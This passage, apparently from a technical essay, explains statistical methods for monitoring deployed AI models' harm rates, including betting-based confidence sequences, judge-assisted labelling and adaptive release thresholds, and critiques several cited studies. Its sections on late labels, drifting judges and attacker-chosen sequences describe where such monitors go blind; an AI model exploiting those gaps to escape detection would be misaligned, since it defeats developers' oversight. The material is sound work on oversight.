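Prinster and colleagues ran three main experiments. In the first, which involved no change of model, they tested their extension of conformal risk control to losses that can rise as a threshold tightens. They used it to remove doubtful claims from GPT-3.5's answers to medical questions. The share of the remaining claims that were false stayed at or below each target, and the method kept at least as many true claims as rival methods did.

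In the second experiment, the system did cause a shift. A learner repeatedly chose which data to collect next from three numerical datasets, and some choices broke an artificial constraint. The method held violations to the 20% target while prediction error fell, and on some datasets the error ended lower than it did without control.

In the third, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences for a synthetic problem that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without control, over 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. The method kept the infeasible share near the chosen limit, and limits above 60% slightly improved the best solutions, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

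These limits are far looser than the 1% or 2% a developer would want for harm, and neither experiment with a changing policy involved answers to real users. For now, conformal policy control is a promising way to choose how much to change a model in an update, but I would still want new trusted labels for the updated model's answers before publishing a bound on its harm rate.

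## Bounds that stay valid while the model is being monitored

A developer who collects trusted labels throughout deployment will want to check the harm rate regularly. But if they recompute an ordinary 95% bound every week and act the first time it crosses the limit, the chance of an error is far higher than 5%.

Suppose the harm rate and the limit are both exactly 1%, and reviewers label 300 new outputs a week. The developer raises an alarm in any week when at least seven of them are harmful. The chance of a false alarm is 3.3% in any given week, and the chance of at least one over 52 weeks is 82%. The same problem arises if the developer waits for a week in which the upper bound falls below the limit, as it did for the developer who tried twenty prompts. A week with no harmful outputs gives an upper bound just below 1%, and the chance of at least one such week in the year is 93%.

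Pooling all the labels collected so far slows this build-up but doesn't stop it. By the law of the iterated logarithm, a test repeated forever at a fixed confidence level will eventually raise a false alarm if the harm rate is exactly at the limit. A developer who plans 52 checks can compute each exact bound at an error level of δ/52, but then needs 692 harmless outputs, rather than 299, to bring the bound below 1%.

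### Confidence sequences and e-values

A confidence sequence is a series of bounds U₁, U₂, … that all hold together with the stated confidence:

P(θ ≤ Uₙ for every n) ≥ 1 − δ.

The developer can check it after every label and stop at any time, for any reason. Statisticians call such methods anytime-valid.

Many of these bounds use e-values. An e-value for a hypothesis is a nonnegative number, computed from the data, with an expected value of at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. By Markov's inequality, the e-value of a true hypothesis reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ, so a large e-value is evidence against the hypothesis. To get a confidence sequence, the developer tests every possible value of θ and keeps those whose e-value has never reached 1/δ.

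### A betting test

To test the claim that the harm rate is at most α, imagine a gambler who starts with wealth M₀ = 1 and bets on harm. Before seeing the label of output i, the gambler chooses a bet κᵢ between 0 and 1/α, using only earlier data. The wealth then becomes

Mᵢ = Mᵢ₋₁ × (1 + κᵢ(Hᵢ − α)).

A harmful output increases the wealth and a harmless one reduces it. If the chance of harm given everything seen so far is θᵢ, the expected multiplier is 1 + κᵢ(θᵢ − α). This is at most 1 whenever θᵢ ≤ α, so no betting strategy can make the wealth grow on average while the claim is true.

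Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the wealth ever gets large:

P(Mᵢ ≥ 1/δ for some i) ≤ δ.

For δ = 5%, the alarm threshold is 20. To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20. The expected final wealth is still at most 1, because choosing when to stop can't make unfavourable bets favourable. If the chance of reaching 20 were above 5%, the expected wealth would exceed 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible.

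For example, let α = 2% and κ = 5. A harmful output multiplies the wealth by 1 + 5 × 0.98 = 5.9, and a harmless one by 1 − 5 × 0.02 = 0.9.

| Output | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful? | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Wealth | 0.90 | 0.81 | 4.78 | 4.30 | 3.87 | 22.8 |

The wealth passes 20 at the sixth output, so the developer raises an alarm. If the true rate were exactly 2%, the expected multiplier would be 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 5.9 = 1.

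A bet of 5 is too large for detecting a moderate rise. If θ were 5%, the expected wealth would grow by 15% per output, but only because of a few very lucky sequences, and in a typical long sequence the wealth would shrink. Typical growth is fastest with a bet of (θ − α)/(α(1 − α)), or about 1.5, which brings the wealth to 20 after roughly 184 labels.

A long safe period makes the test slow to react. At a harm rate of 1%, this smaller bet typically reduces the wealth to less than a billionth of its starting value after 1,000 labels. If the harm rate then rises to 5%, an alarm takes about 1,500 more labels, compared with 184 for a test that is just starting. Bets that shrink when harm is rare reduce this delay. The developer can also divide the starting wealth into twelve parts and start betting with one part each month. If the claim is true, the total still has at most a 5% chance of reaching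 20. A newly started part needs only about 1.8 times as many labels to raise an alarm as a new test with all the starting wealth.

To certify a model instead, the gambler bets against the claim that the harm rate is at least α, and multiplies the wealth by 1 + κ(α − H). *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* uses bets of this kind, with κ capped at 0.5. With κ fixed at 0.5 and α at 1%, certification takes 601 harmless outputs in a row, about twice as many as a single exact bound needs, but the developer can check after every label. One harmful output roughly halves the wealth, and recovering takes about 137 more harmless ones.

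### Adding a judge to the test

Suppose a judge labels every output, and each output also gets a trusted label with a known probability π. Let ξ = 1 if an output gets a trusted label and 0 otherwise. The test can then replace H with

Ĥ = J + ξ(H − J)/π.

Reviewers measure the judge's error, H − J, on only a fraction π of cases, and dividing the measured errors by π makes up for the unchecked cases. The expected value of Ĥ is therefore E[J] + E[H − J] = θ, however inaccurate the judge is. This is a sequential form of prediction-powered inference, and *Prediction-Powered E-Values* proves that the same correction works for e-values in general.

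A small π widens the range of Ĥ. When reviewers check an output, a missed harm counts as 1/π and a false alarm counts as 1 − 1/π. The wealth is sure to stay nonnegative only if the bet κ is at most 1/(1/π − 1 + α). With a 2% limit (α = 0.02), the maximum bet is 50 if every output gets a trusted label, but only 0.11 if one in ten does.

The table shows roughly how long an alarm takes if α is 2%, the true harm rate is 5% and π is 10%. Each row uses the best constant bet. Judges A and B have the same error rates as before.

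| Evidence used | Outputs before an alarm | Trusted labels used |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted labels alone | 1,840 | 184 |
| Judge A's flags | 3,750 | 375 |
| Judge A, with each flag counted as 0.3 | 1,400 | 140 |
| Judge B's flags | 1,400 | 140 |
| A perfect judge | 980 | 98 |

Judge A's false alarms add enough noise to double the delay. But J can be any prediction made before the trusted label arrives, and the judge becomes useful if each flag counts as 0.3, roughly the share of Judge A's flags that are correct at θ = 2%. Even a perfect judge does not quite halve the number of trusted labels needed, because the bet is capped. If reviewers labelled only 1% of outputs, an alarm with a perfect judge would take about 10,000 outputs.

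### Experiments with labelled monitoring

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) introduced supervised risk monitoring in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, which compares a model's average risk since deployment with its risk before. The developer computes an upper bound on the earlier risk and a confidence sequence of lower bounds on the average since deployment. The method raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' error levels. This guarantee requires independent data and bounded losses, but it holds however the population shifts.

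However, after a long safe period, the average is slow to show a new problem. If the harm rate is 0.5% for a year and then rises to 5%, the average since deployment takes another 26 weeks to reach 2%. The betting test checks whether the harm rate has ever exceeded the limit, so a short spike can justify an alarm even if the average is still low.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) added a judge to supervised monitoring. At each step, the method had one trusted label and 15 unlabelled cases, and it used the trusted label to correct the judge. The guarantee therefore requires no assumption about the judge's accuracy.

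In one test, Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model, was monitored on question-answering benchmarks, with harder questions added from step 200. The average error rate crossed the limit at step 280. Supervised monitoring raised an alarm at about step 530, and the new method at about step 500. In a second test, on images with gradually increasing noise, the true crossing was at step 600. Supervised monitoring raised an alarm at about step 800, and the new method at about step 760.

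The improvement depends on the judge. If the method gives the judge full weight, its estimates can range from −1 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, which loosens the confidence sequence. With full weight, the average alarm time on the question-answering task was 528 steps for the weakest judge, almost no better than supervised monitoring, and 461 for GPT-4.1. Setting the weight from earlier data lowered these times to 509 and 450. Zhang and colleagues generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, so a developer who wants 5% can expect longer delays.

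*Prediction-Powered E-Values* tested a betting monitor on a model that predicts forest cover, with trusted labels for only 0.5% of cases. When the researchers corrupted a growing share of the labels to imitate drift, the corrected monitor raised an alarm much earlier than one that used the trusted labels alone. A monitor that treated the predictions as true raised its alarm even earlier, but the risk had not yet crossed the limit. In a related test with an abrupt change, the corrected method detected a change that the method using trusted labels alone missed.

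That method requires the developer to choose at random, with known probabilities, which cases to label. Csillag, Struchiner and colleagues (2025) drop this requirement in *Extending Prediction-Powered Inference Through Conformal Prediction*, so they can use labels that happen to arrive. They compute a conformal set of plausible labels for each case and bet as if the least harmful label in the set were true. They then subtract a penalty for the rate at which the sets omit the true label. On the forest data, this also raised an alarm much sooner than using the occasional labels alone.

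The penalty matters when harm is rare. If the sets omit the true label 1% of the time and the limit is 2%, the test gains evidence only when more than 3% of outputs have a set containing only "harmful". The theorem also requires the omission rate at each step, but the online calibration in the experiment controls only its long-run average. If the labelled cases are unusually easy, the true omission rate could be much higher than the estimate.

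### Monitoring without new labels

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, monitor image classifiers that keep updating themselves on unlabelled data. They use the model's uncertainty as a proxy for error, and their only labels come from before deployment. For 0/1 harm, they again use the fact that the harm rate equals the flag rate minus false alarms plus misses.

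The bound relies on an assumption instead of new labels. False alarms, as a share of all cases, must not have risen by more than the share of missed errors in deployment. Both shares are averages over the deployment so far. The average harm rate is then at least the average flag rate minus the old share of false alarms. Judge A's old share is 3.9%. If the harm rate θ rises to 5% and the judge's error rates stay the same, it flags 8.3% of outputs, which gives a lower bound of 8.3% − 3.9% = 4.4%.

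If instead θ stays at 2% and a change of topic doubles Judge A's false-alarm rate to 8%, the judge flags 9.6% of outputs. The same calculation then gives a lower bound of 5.7%, which raises a false alarm. If the judge starts missing more harm, the lower bound remains valid but may be too low to raise an alarm. A method that gives only a lower bound can't certify that a model is safe.

With 1,000 labelled calibration images and a 20% limit on the false-alarm probability, the monitor raised no alarm on unchanged ImageNet photographs. Under severe noise, it raised an alarm within 25 steps for every updating method tested. It also detected a model that had collapsed into giving every image the same label. The assumption held in most tests, but under severe noise it failed throughout for a model that did not update itself. Checking the assumption requires deployment labels, as Schirmer and colleagues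 acknowledge. In Zhang and colleagues' gradual-noise test, this monitor never raised an alarm.

### Updating the threshold

A developer can also adjust a gate continually. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, makes a small change after each label. For a gate, let Lᵢ = 1 if output i is both harmful and released. The next threshold is

tᵢ₊₁ = tᵢ + γ(Lᵢ − α),

where γ is the step size. A harmful release makes the gate stricter, and any other outcome loosens it slightly.

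Adding up the updates gives an average loss of α + (tₙ₊₁ − t₁)/(γn) over n outputs. If scores range from 0 to 1, the gate releases nothing once the threshold t reaches 1, so t cannot exceed 1 + γ. For a starting threshold of 0, the average loss is therefore at most α + (1 + γ)/(γn). With α = 2%, γ = 0.01 and 10,000 outputs, this bound is about 3%. It holds for any sequence of outputs, even one an attacker chooses.

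However, it does not bound the harm rate in any particular week. Starting from t = 0, the gate could release about 100 harmful outputs in a row before closing. As in conformal risk control, the average is taken over all outputs, released or not, so the harmful share of released outputs can be much higher. The rule also needs a true label for every released output, because a judge's labels would again limit only the releases that the judge flags.

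### Sixteen transfers to new data

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* compared fixed and updated thresholds on 16 pairings of a model with a change of dataset. Six models switched from finding names in news text to finding them in social media posts and, separately, in Wikipedia. Four models switched from trivia questions to questions from Google searches. The aim was to keep the average loss among released outputs to 10%. Without a gate, the average loss on the new data was between 40% and 84%.

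| Method | Transfers that missed the 10% limit |
|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 14 of 16 |
| Updated threshold, at each of seven step sizes | 14 of 16 |
| Anytime-valid monitor with labels for all outputs | 0 of 16 |
| Anytime-valid monitor with labels for released outputs only | 14 of 16 |

The monitor with all the labels certified no threshold on any transfer, so it released nothing and met the limit. By the earlier formula for the minimum share withheld, any gate would have had to withhold at least 33% to 83% of outputs to meet the limit. On easier data, the same monitor released 65% of one model's data-extraction outputs under the 10% limit, with no errors. Under a 40% limit, it released 97% of another set, with an average loss of 26%.

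The result for updated thresholds is poor evidence against adaptive conformal inference, because the paper's update subtracts the loss instead of adding it. Harmful releases therefore loosen the gate. Consistent with this error, the gate released at least 90% of outputs in eight of the 16 runs at the main step size. On the search questions, it released 92% of one model's answers and 73% of those were wrong, so about 67% of all that model's answers were both wrong and released. With the correct sign, the rule would have kept that figure to about 13% over the 3,610 questions. It could still have missed the paper's target, which applies only to released outputs.

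Updating did help when the shift was gradual. With data split in its original order, such as news articles by date, a fixed threshold missed the limit in 15 of 25 cases, while an updated threshold missed it in 1. When the researcher made difficult examples up to three times as common, the share of cases that missed the limit rose from 8% to 56% with a fixed threshold but stayed below 12% with updating. The paper attributes these figures to an "original run", so it is unclear whether they came from the rule with the wrong sign.

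The paper argues that a monitor needs labels for withheld outputs as well as released ones. In its proof, an attacker makes the first released output harmful, which immediately raises the average loss among released outputs to 100%. But the same attack works against a monitor with every label, because it also has to decide whether to release each output before that output's label is available. Labels on withheld outputs let a developer test a threshold before using it, which is valuable when conditions change slowly, but they can't guarantee that the next output is safe if conditions can change arbitrarily.

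The monitor that has every label also uses a bound that is loose when harm is rare. With a single threshold and 95% confidence, that bound would require about 29,000 harmless outputs to certify a 1% limit, while the betting test above requires 601.

### Late labels and a drifting judge

Some labels take weeks to arrive, and labels for harmful cases may arrive first because users complain about them. A betting test that processes labels as they arrive would then process a disproportionate share of harmful cases early and could raise a false alarm. The developer can avoid this by fixing the order of the outputs in advance and waiting for each label before moving to the next.

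Waiting for trusted labels can take much longer than collecting the outputs to test. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs a day, trusted labels take 30 days, and the harm rate rises to 5%. With Judge B and labels for a tenth of outputs, the test needs about 1,400 outputs, or a day and a half of traffic. By the time those labels arrive, the model has produced about 31,400 outputs, of which about 1,570 are harmful. An adaptive gate could also release up to 30,000 harmful outputs before the first label changes its threshold. Until the labels arrive, the developer has only the judge's flags, which can justify a precautionary pause but carry no guarantee.

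Fresh random labels protect against a judge whose error rates change. Suppose θ rises to 5% while Judge B's sensitivity falls from 60% to 20%. Judge B then flags only 1.1% of outputs, and correcting that figure with the old error rates gives 1.7%, so both figures are below the 2% limit. The betting test with fresh labels remains valid and typically raises an alarm after about 1,900 outputs instead of 1,400.

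This protection depends on π being the actual chance that a label arrives. If reviewers skip difficult cases and the developer leaves those cases out, the test could miss the same harm that the judge misses. For an upper bound on the harm rate, the developer can count every skipped case as harmful, which keeps the bound valid but makes it looser.
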